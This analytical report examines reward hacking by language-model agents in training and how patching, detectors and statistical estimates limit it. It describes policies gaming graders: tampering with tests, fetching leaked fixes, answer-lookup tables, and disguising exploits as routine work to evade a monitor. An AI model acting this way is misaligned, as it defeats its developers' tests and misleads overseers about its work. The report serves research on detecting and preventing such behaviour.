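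One of their examples shows why new exploits are easy to find. The question was how to weigh the risks of stroke and bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric gave high scores to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk or recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. New criteria penalized both errors, and the average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48. But an answer can contain many other medical errors, and each may need its own criterion. In about a third of the 12,147 exploit cases the researchers classified, the answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized. Another 29% depended on loosely worded criteria, such as one that gives credit for mentioning a topic "in some way".

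### What separates the cases that converged

Separating the agent from the grader made the largest difference. In Zeng and colleagues' Terminal Bench experiment, separation alone cut Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% when the model could not see the verifier. Fifteen rounds of patching without separation cut it only to 33.3%. The difference was larger when Opus 5 used published tricks, which succeeded in 82% of attempts after patching alone and in 5% after patching and separation together. This agrees with the pattern in Wang and colleagues' ten benchmarks, and it is stronger evidence because the experiment compared the defences on the same tasks with the same attackers.

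The kind of task also affects how well patching works. On WebArena and OSWorld, the flaws that survived the first patch were in a few scoring rules, WebArena's for short answers and OSWorld's for giving up, and three rounds of attack and repair stopped the attacks. A medical rubric would have to anticipate every serious error, so each new criterion removes only a small part of what can go wrong. The supply of exploits against a rubric may still be finite if answers are limited in length, but the 84% figure after a first patch shows no sign that it is running out.

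KernelBench also benefited from a shared verifier. The fixers contributed 171 patches from 45 tasks, and the final verifier for matrix multiplication used 15 of them, none written for that task. Zhong and colleagues group these 15 into six kinds of defense, such as running the submission and the reference program in separate processes. Together these defenses stopped all the attacks based on the 15 published strategies, which suggests that the known tricks relied on a smaller number of mechanisms. Sharing can also spread bad patches. In round 11 a fixer noticed the blocked loading function and restored it, but the loop then copied the faulty defense back from other tasks.

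None of the experiments shows a verifier running out of exploits against an attacker that can read its source and is stronger than the attacker that guided the repairs. The clearest convergence was against attackers that could not see the verifier. A policy in training usually falls between these cases, because it cannot read the verifier but learns from the rewards of thousands of attempts.

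## What happens when environments are patched while a policy trains

A patch applied during training often closes an exploit the policy has already learned. Suppose a policy attempts a hard task 16 times, cheats successfully 12 times and fails the other four. Under Xiaomi's scoring, each cheat scores +0.25. Once a patch blocks the exploit, all 16 attempts fail and score zero, so the policy learns nothing from the task, not even to stop trying the exploit. If a later attempt gets around the patch while the other 15 fail, it scores +0.94, so training reinforces the workaround almost four times as strongly as it reinforced each original cheat. An honest solution would score just as well, but on a hard task the policy may find a variation of the old exploit first.

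The attack-and-repair loops described earlier could not show this effect, because training never changed their attackers.

### Hide-and-seek and other games

In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In early versions the space had no edge. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders, who had a head start, grabbed a wall and ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. OpenAI enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

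The game then went as the researchers had hoped for a while. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes, and the seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps. Later, both teams found flaws in the physics simulator. Agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter. Hiders learned to keep ramps from the seekers by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the outer wall. If this was the wall that the researchers had added to stop the running, their repair made the later exploit possible.

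Baker and co-workers wrote in OpenAI's post on the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. An audit using the untrained agents would almost certainly have missed box surfing, which depends on skills that took a very long time to learn. But competition, as well as patching, pushed these agents to look for new strategies. Each team's progress made the other team's strategy obsolete, so they would have kept searching even if nobody had patched the environment.

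Agents for the strategy game StarCraft II also exploited more than one flaw. They earned reward for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. They also ran out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues report that this second exploit appeared after the researchers patched the shield exploit. However, one of the researchers recalls it from the first experiments, which did not use the damage reward, so the patch may not have led to it.

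Some patches work. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began exploring the map. A collection of surprising anecdotes probably underrepresents patches that work.

### Leaked answers in software tasks

*Avalon-M1* trained groups of up to nine cooperating agents in 147 environments and audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. It first found many kinds of flaw through these audits rather than by reviewing the code.

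In one group of software repair tasks, agents could find the official fix in the version history. After the team removed it, an audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team concluded that closing one route had often shifted the cheating to another. The team gives no figure for downloads before the cleanup, so some of this behavior may not have been new.

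An agent's response to a defense is clearer in a task to write a C compiler. The agents could see the test programs, and the sandbox contained gcc, a standard compiler, because the task needed some of its functions. The grader also used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing, to catch compilers that only looked up the expected outputs. One agent ran gcc on the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table. It indexed the table by each program's structure, ignoring names and spacing, so the table matched all 518 altered copies. Its submission scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

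The team then made changes that also altered the programs' structure, such as adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. The team considers generating new programs for every test the complete fix, because this would defeat any table of stored answers, however the agent indexed it, while each kind of alteration defeats only some tables.

*Maco-RL* (2026), another account of training agents, describes three similar leaks. Models retrieved fixes from the version history, copied a finished implementation from a build folder, and recovered code from a parallel source directory. The developers deleted all three sources and began restoring protected test files before grading. They do not report whether the models then found other exploits.

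### How Tencent repairs environments during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, researchers at Tencent automated the whole process. When their system detects a cheat, it leaves the reward unchanged and repairs the environment for later attempts. Removing the reward would create an incentive for the policy to hide its cheating and would penalize honest solutions that the detector had flagged by mistake.

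Four detectors examine every rollout that passes the tests:

- One looks for changes to the tests or to the files that control them.
- Another looks for code that reads data files or unusual environment variables while the tests run.
- A third looks for tricks such as redefining equality, so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one.
- The last runs the solution again in a clean sandbox without the data files.

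None of them reads the model's reasoning. If they did, cheats that the model described openly in its reasoning would be fixed sooner than cheats it disguised, so training would again favor hiding them.

When a detector raises an alarm, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes a patch. It has up to three tries to meet three conditions. The patch must leave the task description, function signatures and scored checks intact. The exploits that triggered the repair must fail when the system replays them. And the reference solution, along with earlier solutions that raised no alarm, must still pass.

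Together, the gates filter out false alarms. If a detector flags an honest solution, the patch would have to reject that solution while accepting others that behave the same way, which no faithful patch can do. In two runs, the researchers counted 448 false alarms among 29,709 correct solutions, and the gates rejected every resulting patch. This protection is weaker if correct solutions can behave differently on the tests, because a patch could then accept some and reject others.

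Finally, the system copies successful structural fixes to similar tasks and checks again that each task is intact and that honest solutions pass. The main version is given information about which tasks share a design. Another version, which infers this from file permissions and test structure, did about as well.

### Twenty training runs

The researchers tested the method in 20 runs with Qwen3-4B, a small model. They first fine-tuned it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 cheating examples. In most runs, they then trained it for 160 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, on 256 programming tasks in eight families. Each family had its own kind of flaw, such as editable tests or readable answer files.

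Without any defense, there was little cheating for about 50 steps. It then rose quickly and reached 66% of rollouts in the last ten steps. The table gives the average over each run, along with results on 120 new tasks that still had their flaws. A new task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Defense | Cheating during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.7% |
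| Penalty based on reading the model's full output | 39.55% | 24.2% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.62% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on the four detectors | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Repair before training, one task at a time | 37.19% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with copying | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, one task at a time | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, with copying | 0.06% | 46.7% |

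The model solved 24.2% of the new tasks before reinforcement learning, so by this measure it learned nothing useful from the undefended run. After that run, it cheated in 83% of its attempts at those tasks. The model from the best repair run never cheated on them, although it could have.

Penalizing cheating that a monitor model flagged in the output made the cheating slightly worse. The policy learned to describe its exploits as "cache preheating" and similar routine work, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Removing flagged tasks eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

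Repairing tasks one at a time before training failed. The system searched only for flaws that the initial policy could reach, and it fixed nine tasks. Copying those kinds of fixes extended the protection to 192 tasks and kept cheating about as low as repair during training did, even when that repair handled one task at a time. Either copying fixes or repairing tasks during training was therefore enough to prevent nearly all the cheating in this experiment.

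The other 64 tasks stayed exploitable throughout that run. They belonged to two families whose flaws the early search had missed, and they accounted for 14 of the run's 19 remaining cheats. The researchers think cheating never became common there because the policy could no longer learn to cheat on the other tasks. Repair during training without copying also supports this explanation. It patched only 81 tasks, yet cheating fell to zero in the last ten steps. A developer may therefore not need to fix every flaw, as long as training stops rewarding cheating before it becomes a habit.

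The policy trained with repair during training solved 56 of the 120 new tasks, compared with 50 for the one trained with repair before training with copying. This difference is small, particularly since the researchers ran each configuration only once, with the same random seed. When they waited 50 steps before applying each patch, the policy solved 47, even though it cheated almost as little.

### A habit that outlasts its flaw

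Late repair had a much weaker effect. The researchers continued training a policy that had already learned to cheat, this time with repairs. Successful cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the policy still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at the unpatched new tasks.

The researchers counted only cheats that passed the tests, so the fall to zero mainly shows that the exploits had stopped working. The policy was still inclined to cheat, so if developers added environments after a repair, it would be inclined to exploit any new flaw in them. This is a reason to return to an earlier copy of the model, as Anthropic did in February 2026, instead of only patching the environments.

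### Loopholes the policy had not seen

The researchers also tested the trained models on two kinds of loophole absent from training. One exposed the expected answers in an encoded environment variable, and the other exposed an old copy of them in a hidden folder. The undefended model used the hidden folder in 52% of attempts but never used the encoded variable. The policy that had learned to cheat before its repairs started did so in 24% of its attempts across the two kinds. The models trained with repairs from the start of reinforcement learning used neither.

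The repairs had not closed those loopholes, but the models did not try them. The initial model had not used them either, so the repairs prevented the models from learning to exploit them. The test was also fairly small, with 512 attempts per model. A model that used such a loophole once in 1,000 attempts would have a 60% chance of never doing so in the test, but it could still use the loophole while training on these tasks and have that behavior reinforced.

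The main experiment provides little evidence about how many flaws an ordinary set of environments has, because the researchers built the eight families themselves and designed detectors for flaws of those kinds. Eleven original patches and 341 copies secured all 256 tasks, which is plausible for a supply that started with eight designs. The experiment shows that repair can keep up with a policy when the flaws are few, widely shared and easy to detect.

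A smaller experiment came closer to offering an open-ended supply of exploits. It used 32 tasks with none of the structural flaws, but the visible tests covered only two or three examples. In one task, the program must find the largest possible greatest common divisor of two numbers computed from an input *a* and any smaller positive number. For the two examples, 3 and 7, the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and the four detectors could not detect it because the code did not access anything it shouldn't.

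The researchers added a fifth detector, which generates five new inputs from the task description and checks whether the solutions that passed give the same outputs. If they don't, at least one solution is wrong, and the system adds tests. After 88 such additions, average cheating was 2.1%, compared with 22.3% without them. It was still 1.9% in the last ten steps. Each wrong formula in these tasks may need its own test, so less of one repair can be reused in the next task.

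### Xiaomi's clean screening and the cheating that followed

The production run in *MiMo-V2.6* tests what happens after an attacker stops finding exploits. Xiaomi's engineers gave their hack agent examples of earlier cheating, such as recovering answers from cached files and from installed copies of the target project. The agent checked these routes and looked for others.

Xiaomi's account plots how the share of environments the agent could hack changed over successive rounds of cleanup, but doesn't state the individual values or the number of rounds. The share necessarily ended at zero because the engineers kept going until it did. It is also an imperfect measure of how many distinct exploits remain, since one repair to a shared flaw could clear thousands of environments, while a rare mechanism could survive in a few and barely change the curve.

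Confirmed cheating nevertheless appeared during training, in up to 2% of rollouts, or about 500 of the roughly 25,000 in each step. A grading agent, which could inspect the code and run tests, looked for evidence that a solution depended on an outside or leaked answer. At least some leaks had therefore probably survived the screening or opened after it. When the hack agent failed to find exploits, it had reached the limit of what it could find.

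The low rate also doesn't show that few flaws remained. A confirmed cheat received zero reward, so training discouraged cheating even while the flaw was still open. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples in which it recognized its own cheating and returned to the task. Without these measures, the same environments might have produced far more cheating. The policy could also have learned to cheat in ways the grader didn't detect, as Tencent's policy did with a weaker monitor.

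In a separate comparison, Xiaomi trained models without this grader. Under pressure to pass tests, the models increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Some of these changes would be exploits by most definitions and others just bad programming, so the amount of cheating left after a repair also depends on what the auditors count as cheating.

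### SocioHack's accumulating loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* offers the strongest case for an endless supply of exploits. Its test collection, SocioHack, has 72 simulated systems of rules. The researchers based 32 on real regulations, with later amendments removed. They built another 20 around planted loopholes, then rewrote those as fictional worlds to make the remaining 20.

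The policy reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. After each round, the system turns successful exploits into new written rules and adds them to the policy's instructions. A plan that breaks one of these rules gets no reward, while any other valid plan gets a reward of at least 0.5, which rises with a better score.

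Most runs lasted 10 rounds, but the researchers extended five to 100.

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

On average, scores leveled off early while loopholes kept accumulating, though two of the five runs peaked much later than the others. The supply of loopholes seems to yield less and less without ever running out.

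The design of the patches explains much of it. The hidden actions, their consequences and the scoring system stayed the same, so a combination of actions that scored well continued to score well. The patches only prohibited plans in words, so the policy could still earn the reward by describing much the same actions in language they didn't cover. Even a plan with a poor score earned something for complying, so training encouraged the policy to adapt its wording. Changing the scoring system so that the underlying actions no longer earned a reward would have been closer to the repairs that worked in software environments.

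Some later patches addressed different strategies. In the patent environment, the first patch stopped drug companies from delaying a generic competitor with several successive 30-month waiting periods, as US law has since 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, and then the use of slightly reformulated drugs to prolong exclusivity. All of these strategies delay competition, but a rule against one leaves the others available. That makes them separate mechanisms under the repair test used here, so the 64 loopholes were not all rewordings of a single trick.

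The search may also have been becoming less productive, which a cumulative count of loopholes cannot show. In the final round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments and 17% for airline tickets. If the pass rate is the share of plans that complied with the patches, the policy had almost stopped finding acceptable plans. But one round is too little to establish a trend, and strict patches could also have blocked legitimate plans.

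SocioHack also includes a comparison that helps separate the effect of learning from the effect of patches, in which the model saw the growing list of patches without being trained. On the historical regulations, this model's plans matched 43% of the real amendments that the researchers had removed, compared with 61% for the trained policy. On the fictional worlds, the two were almost equal, at 51% and 52%, and sampling many plans from the untrained model did better than either, at 61%. Learning helped most where several loopholes interacted and helped little where there was one planted loophole.

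### A language model as referee

The SocioHack results depend heavily on judgments by Gemini. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions about whether a plan exploited the loophole that a real amendment had closed. Gemini agreed with the final human verdict in 93 cases, although the first two annotators had agreed in only 83. In another check, people accepted about 90% of Gemini's translations of plans into actions.

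These checks support the claim that the policy rediscovered real loopholes. They provide less support for the accumulating count, which requires deciding whether two plans exploit different loopholes. Matching plans to known amendments doesn't show that the judge can do this reliably. One airline plan combined hidden-city tickets, carry-on luggage and other tactics and matched nine of the ten historical amendments, so it could count as one loophole or nine, depending on the counting rule.

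A policy could also gain reward from errors in the 10% of translations that people rejected. The researchers tested for this by asking the policy which of two plans would score higher, and it could not reliably tell. This is some evidence that the policy was not deliberately exploiting the simulator, but training can reinforce wording that happens to score well even if the policy can't predict the score when asked. A stronger test would have human experts group a sample of early and late plans by mechanism, without knowing which round each plan came from.

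### Cheating from one model generation to the next

If patching were depleting the supply of exploits, each new generation of models would probably cheat less. Anthropic's August 2026 account covers several generations but gives no cheating rate for any of them. It says that the company didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. Anthropic then expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of all environments before and during training.

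That expansion would make a simple comparison of rates misleading. Better detection raises the recorded rate even if cheating stays the same, and the rate falls both when environments improve and when models hide their cheating better. Anthropic also found that people had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed environments in training longer. In some runs, Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

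Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more serious incidents. Its main evidence is the model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments, which behaved much worse in simulations than it had before that training, and much worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports repairing environments, but it doesn't show that fewer flaws remain. The company also found evidence that training aimed at good behavior can substantially reduce cheating, so even a real decline in cheating between model generations would not have to come from repairs.

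To compare generations of models fairly, a developer would keep a set of flawed environments unrepaired and out of training, then run each new generation on it with the same detector. This would measure the models' tendency to cheat separately from the quality of the current environments. Tencent ran a small version of this test, using 120 unpatched tasks and models from different training runs. The developer would also have to run one fixed attacker on a sample of each year's environments to learn whether the environments themselves were improving.

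## How to estimate the exploits that remain

Developers usually stop looking for exploits when their attacker finds nothing more. Xiaomi did this with its hack agent, and the loop that Zhong and colleagues built stops work on a task after three failed attacks. Three failures are weak evidence that no exploits remain, since an attacker that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

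Zhong and colleagues ran three simplified versions of their loop on KernelBench until each met this stopping rule, then attacked the results with published tricks. The version described earlier still let through 52% of those attacks. A version that shared patches between tasks let through 6%, and one that allowed the attacker to read the verifier, but did not share patches, let through 2%.

### What a run of failures shows

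An attacker that succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in about 3/p attempts. Its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. Conversely, if all n attempts fail, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the limit is 1%. After only three, the approximation is useless, and the exact limit is 63%.

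The limit must be much lower to be useful for a whole training run, and that takes many more attempts. To show that a policy would succeed less than once on average in 2.5 million rollouts, a developer would need about 7.5 million failures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, puts the cost of one attempt with a leading commercial model at $5 to $50. At those prices, 300 attempts would cost $1,500 to $15,000, and 7.5 million would cost at least $37.5 million.

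The limit also applies only to that attacker with the same instructions and the same view of the environment. In the later KernelBench experiment, for example, Opus 5 always failed when it could not see the repaired verifiers but usually succeeded when it could. Attempts that build on earlier failures, as in Zhong and colleagues' loop, aren't independent either. If the developer recognizes only half of the successful cheats, the limit doubles to 6/n.

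Even a very low upper limit on an attacker's success rate doesn't show how many mechanisms remain. If an attacker found each of a thousand mechanisms once in a million attempts, its total success rate would be only 0.1%.

### Two attackers and their overlap

*Capture–recapture* estimates a count, such as the number of animals in a population. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

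Suppose attacker A finds 30 exploit mechanisms and attacker B, working separately on the same unpatched environments, finds 24. Twelve are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If A's finds are a fair sample of all the mechanisms, B has found about 40% of the total, which must then be

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the attackers know of 42 of the estimated 60 exploits, so about 18 remain. The estimate is sensitive to luck. An overlap of 10 would have given a total of 72, and an overlap of 14 a total of 51. It is just as sensitive to how people sort the finds. If someone wrongly treats three of the shared mechanisms as different, the overlap drops to nine and the estimated total rises to 80.

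A bigger problem is that attackers tend to find the same easy mechanisms. Suppose there are 100 mechanisms, and each of two attackers has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each attacker finds 26, and about 17 of these are found by both. Together they have found 35, so 65 remain, but the formula estimates a total of about 40, which would leave only five. The estimate is too low even if the attackers never communicate, because the same mechanisms are easy for both.

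This problem is probably severe for two language models of the same generation. Zhong and colleagues expect such models to have correlated repertoires because they learn from similar data. They count this as an advantage, since a hacker from the same generation as the policy is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. That is a fair argument for using such a model as the attacker, but the same correlation is a reason not to use a second one to estimate what the first has missed. Mechanisms that neither model would ever try have no effect on the estimate.

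The estimate will instead be too high if one attacker specializes in tampering with files and the other in numerical tricks, because they will find few of the same exploits even when little is left to find.

A developer can also plant flaws and use them in place of attacker A's findings. If an attacker finds 7 of 20 planted flaws and 21 unplanted ones, it has probably found about 35% of the unplanted flaws too, which puts their total at about 60. When asked to look for exploits, EleutherAI's models found about 35% of the planted ones they had not seen before. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, which would again make the estimate too low.

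*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* provides most of what is needed for such an estimate, because its judge matches the policy's strategies to known patches. The trained policy's strategies matched about 61% of the amendments that lawmakers passed. If the loopholes closed by those amendments were a fair sample of all loopholes, the policy would have found about 61% of the total. They are probably not a fair sample, because lawmakers tend to close the loopholes that people have noticed and used.

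### Mechanisms found only once

With a single attacker, a developer can use how often mechanisms repeat in its own log to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose 200 successful attacks on an unpatched set of environments use 25 mechanisms, of which ten appear once and five appear twice.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success uses a new mechanism is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. Here it is 10/200, or 5%. We can see why by imagining that any given success in the log came last. It would have been a new discovery only if its mechanism appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 10 of the 200 successes.

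The *Chao1 estimate* of the total number of mechanisms is

S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The example gives 25 + 100/10 = 35, so about ten mechanisms remain. If one of the five pairs had turned up only once, the estimate would have been 40.

Chao1 is better read as a minimum. It is about right if the undiscovered mechanisms are as easy to find as the ones seen once or twice, and too low if many are much harder. The program described earlier has 120 faults in six groups, each group ten times harder to find than the last. If nobody repairs anything, testers will find about 75 faults in 1,000 weeks, and Chao1 will estimate a total of about 86. The estimate leaves out 34 faults, nearly all in the two hardest groups, because faults in those groups barely appear in the log.

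### Software testing as species discovery

Both estimators come from fields other than software. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing by treating each input as an animal and each kind of program behavior as a species. Its main hypothesis is that the rare behaviors a fuzzer has already found contain almost all the available information about the behaviors it hasn't found.

In one example, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The species were paths through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 of them twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was seven in a million, or one new path about every minute and a half, but AFL had not found one for almost 18 minutes. After 24 hours the estimate was down to one every 15 minutes,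 but AFL had found a new path 31 seconds earlier. The time since the last find, which is roughly what the usual stopping rule relies on, was misleading in both cases.

Chao1 was less accurate at first. After 12 hours, its estimate from Böhme's counts was about 6,400 paths in total, and after a day it was about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the second estimate, and the new estimate was 5,408.

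AFL also learns in a limited way, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. This can make a forecast inaccurate. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the extrapolation for minute 15 was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most later forecasts were within a percentage point, and across six programs the estimates improved as the runs went on. A policy in training changes far more than AFL does, so its log could contain many such jumps.

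Even when no input has exposed an error, as when the fuzzer never crashed libjpeg-turbo, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this is because an input that exposes an error would also be doing something new. A developer whose attacker always fails could similarly sort the failed attempts by approach. If 2% of attempts used an approach that no other attempt used, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of exploit is at most about 2%.

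All these totals refer to what the same fuzzer could find in unlimited time. Böhme says explicitly that the statistical claims hold only within the fuzzer's search space.

### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with computing power, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. They simulated faster searches by compressing the recorded times, so a simulated run on twice as many machines makes the same discoveries in half the time. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, which makes the results optimistic.

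Finding the same vulnerabilities twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding each additional vulnerability in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. This is the logarithmic growth curve described earlier, and it fitted the vulnerability counts closely. The growth can't continue forever on the main test set, which has 25 programs with one known vulnerability each.

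Each time a developer doubles the audit, it turns up about the same small number of new mechanisms. But a policy that searched as the auditors did, with 100 times as many attempts, would find everything they found about 100 times sooner, so repairing those flaws matters even if many others remain.

### How often people find the same vulnerability

Two 2017 studies measured how often independent searchers find the same vulnerability, and their rates differ by more than a factor of two. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious vulnerabilities and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

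| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organization RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders had found and disclosed under 1% of the underlying vulnerabilities after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and, according to CyberScoop, 40% after 14 years.

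The two studies measured different things. RAND compared one skilled group's private stock of flaws, chosen for their usefulness in attacks, with those that became public. Herr's study counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw to its developer, even if both had used the same fuzzer. Both rates are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw after a patch comes out, and record-keeping is poor. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, for example, but OpenSSL credits only one in its records. The blogger hboeck also objects that RAND's rate leaves out flaws that other private groups had found and kept secret.

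It is hard to estimate a total from either rate. If RAND's stock were a fair sample, outsiders would be finding 5.7% of all vulnerabilities each year, and the total would be about 17 times their yearly finds. But the slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) give two explanations for a low overlap. Vulnerabilities may be plentiful, or the ones in the stock may be hard to find. In the second case, the total could be much smaller.

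Patching makes the estimate unreliable for the Chrome data. Of the 1,798 known vulnerabilities, 1,603 were reported once and about 156 twice (80% of the 195 with duplicates). From these counts, Chao1 would add more than 8,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities. But once Google had patched a flaw, nobody had reason to report it again, so many of the 1,603 might have had duplicates if they had stayed open longer. Chrome's code also changed throughout the eight years.

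The AI discoveries in Firefox have the same problem. GPT-6 Cyber could not rediscover the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, because Mozilla had fixed them. Running GPT-6 Cyber on a copy of Firefox from before April would give a usable overlap between the two models' discoveries. If it found half of the 271 bugs, it would probably have found at most about half of all the bugs such models can find.

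### What a developer would have to log

No published work seems to have applied these estimators to reward exploits yet. The attack-and-repair loops can't supply the data, because the fixer removes each mechanism after its first success. Zhong and colleagues' original audit comes closer, because three models from different companies attacked 1,968 unpatched tasks. The 3,632 successful cheats are public, but someone would still have to sort them by mechanism.

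A developer who wanted an estimate for its own environments would need to keep the following:

- **An unpatched copy.** Repairs can go into the training version while attackers keep working on a frozen one. Repeats cost money. Shape of Code (2023) describes eight fuzzers that hit the same 77 mistakes in one program thousands of times, and many fuzzers have to restart after each crash. Without repeats, though, there is no f₂ and no overlap.
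- **Every attempt, including failures.** The 3/n limit needs the number of attempts, and any comparison between attackers needs their cost in tokens. Reconstructing effort later is difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested defenses against prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, had to estimate its testers' hours from their query activity and a survey.
- **The attacker's circumstances.** These include the model, its instructions, whether it could read the verifier, and which earlier exploits it had seen. An attacker that starts with another's finds can't provide an independent overlap.
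- **The mechanism behind each success.** The sorting should follow the repair test, and whoever does it shouldn't know which attacker made which find. A second person should sort a sample, since a few disagreements can move the estimate a long way.

Even a complete log supports only a short forecast. Böhme cites a recommendation from ecology to extrapolate to no more than about twice the sample size. By that rule, an audit of 25,000 attempts could support a forecast for the next 25,000, or one step of Xiaomi's training.

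## New environments, tools and libraries as a source of new exploits

When developers add tasks, tools or software versions to a training distribution, each addition can bring exploits that no earlier repair could have removed. These new exploits can hide a decline in exploits in the older environments. Something similar happened in OpenBSD, where flaws in newer code hid the decline in flaws in the original code for years.

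### Arrivals and repairs

Suppose λ flawed environments arrive each month, where "flawed" means open to at least one exploit. Developers repair a share μ of those that were open at the start of the month. If S environments are open now, the number next month is

(1 − μ)S + λ.

This number stops changing when repairs equal arrivals, so that μS = λ. The stock therefore settles at

S = λ/μ.

A developer that adds 500 environments a month, 16% of them flawed, adds 80 flawed ones. If it repairs a quarter of its flawed environments each month, their number levels off at 80/0.25 = 320. After a year, a backlog that started at zero reaches about 310 and one that started at 1,000 falls to about 340, so a backlog that shrinks for a year may still never reach zero. As in Yamada's model, developers eventually repair every flaw, but there are always newer ones left to repair.

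A constant stock makes up a smaller share of a growing collection. If the developer keeps every environment, a stock of 320 is 2.7% of the total after two years and 1.1% after five. The share falls less if the developer replaces old tasks with new ones.

The stock grows if λ grows. If the developer adds 50 more environments each month than it did the month before, λ rises by 8 a month and the stock eventually rises by 32 a month. If the number of environments added grows by 5% a month, the stock eventually grows by 5% a month too and doubles about every 14 months.

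These figures assume that repair work expands with the backlog. A team that can repair only 80 environments a month just keeps up with 500 new ones, of which 80 are flawed. If additions rise to 600, 96 are flawed and the backlog grows by 16 a month without limit. Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 cut λ to nearly zero while the company rebuilt its review process.

### How many new environments are flawed

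The 16% in the example comes from an audit by Zhong and colleagues, who reported in June 2026 that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks in five collections were hackable. In October, Zeng and colleagues gave the result as 409 of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful cheats.

The number of tasks changed because the total of 1,968 includes 108 tasks twice. According to Bercovich and colleagues, one of the collections shares 88 tasks with another and 20 with a third. Double counting can't explain the change in the number of hackable tasks. SETA has 238 in both papers, but the count for the other four collections rises from 85 to 171, and Bercovich and colleagues list only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA even with the overlaps included. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the increase.

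The SETA figure, 17% of 1,376 tasks, is therefore safer to rely on. It is also the most relevant here, because SETA's tasks were meant for training and a language model wrote them.

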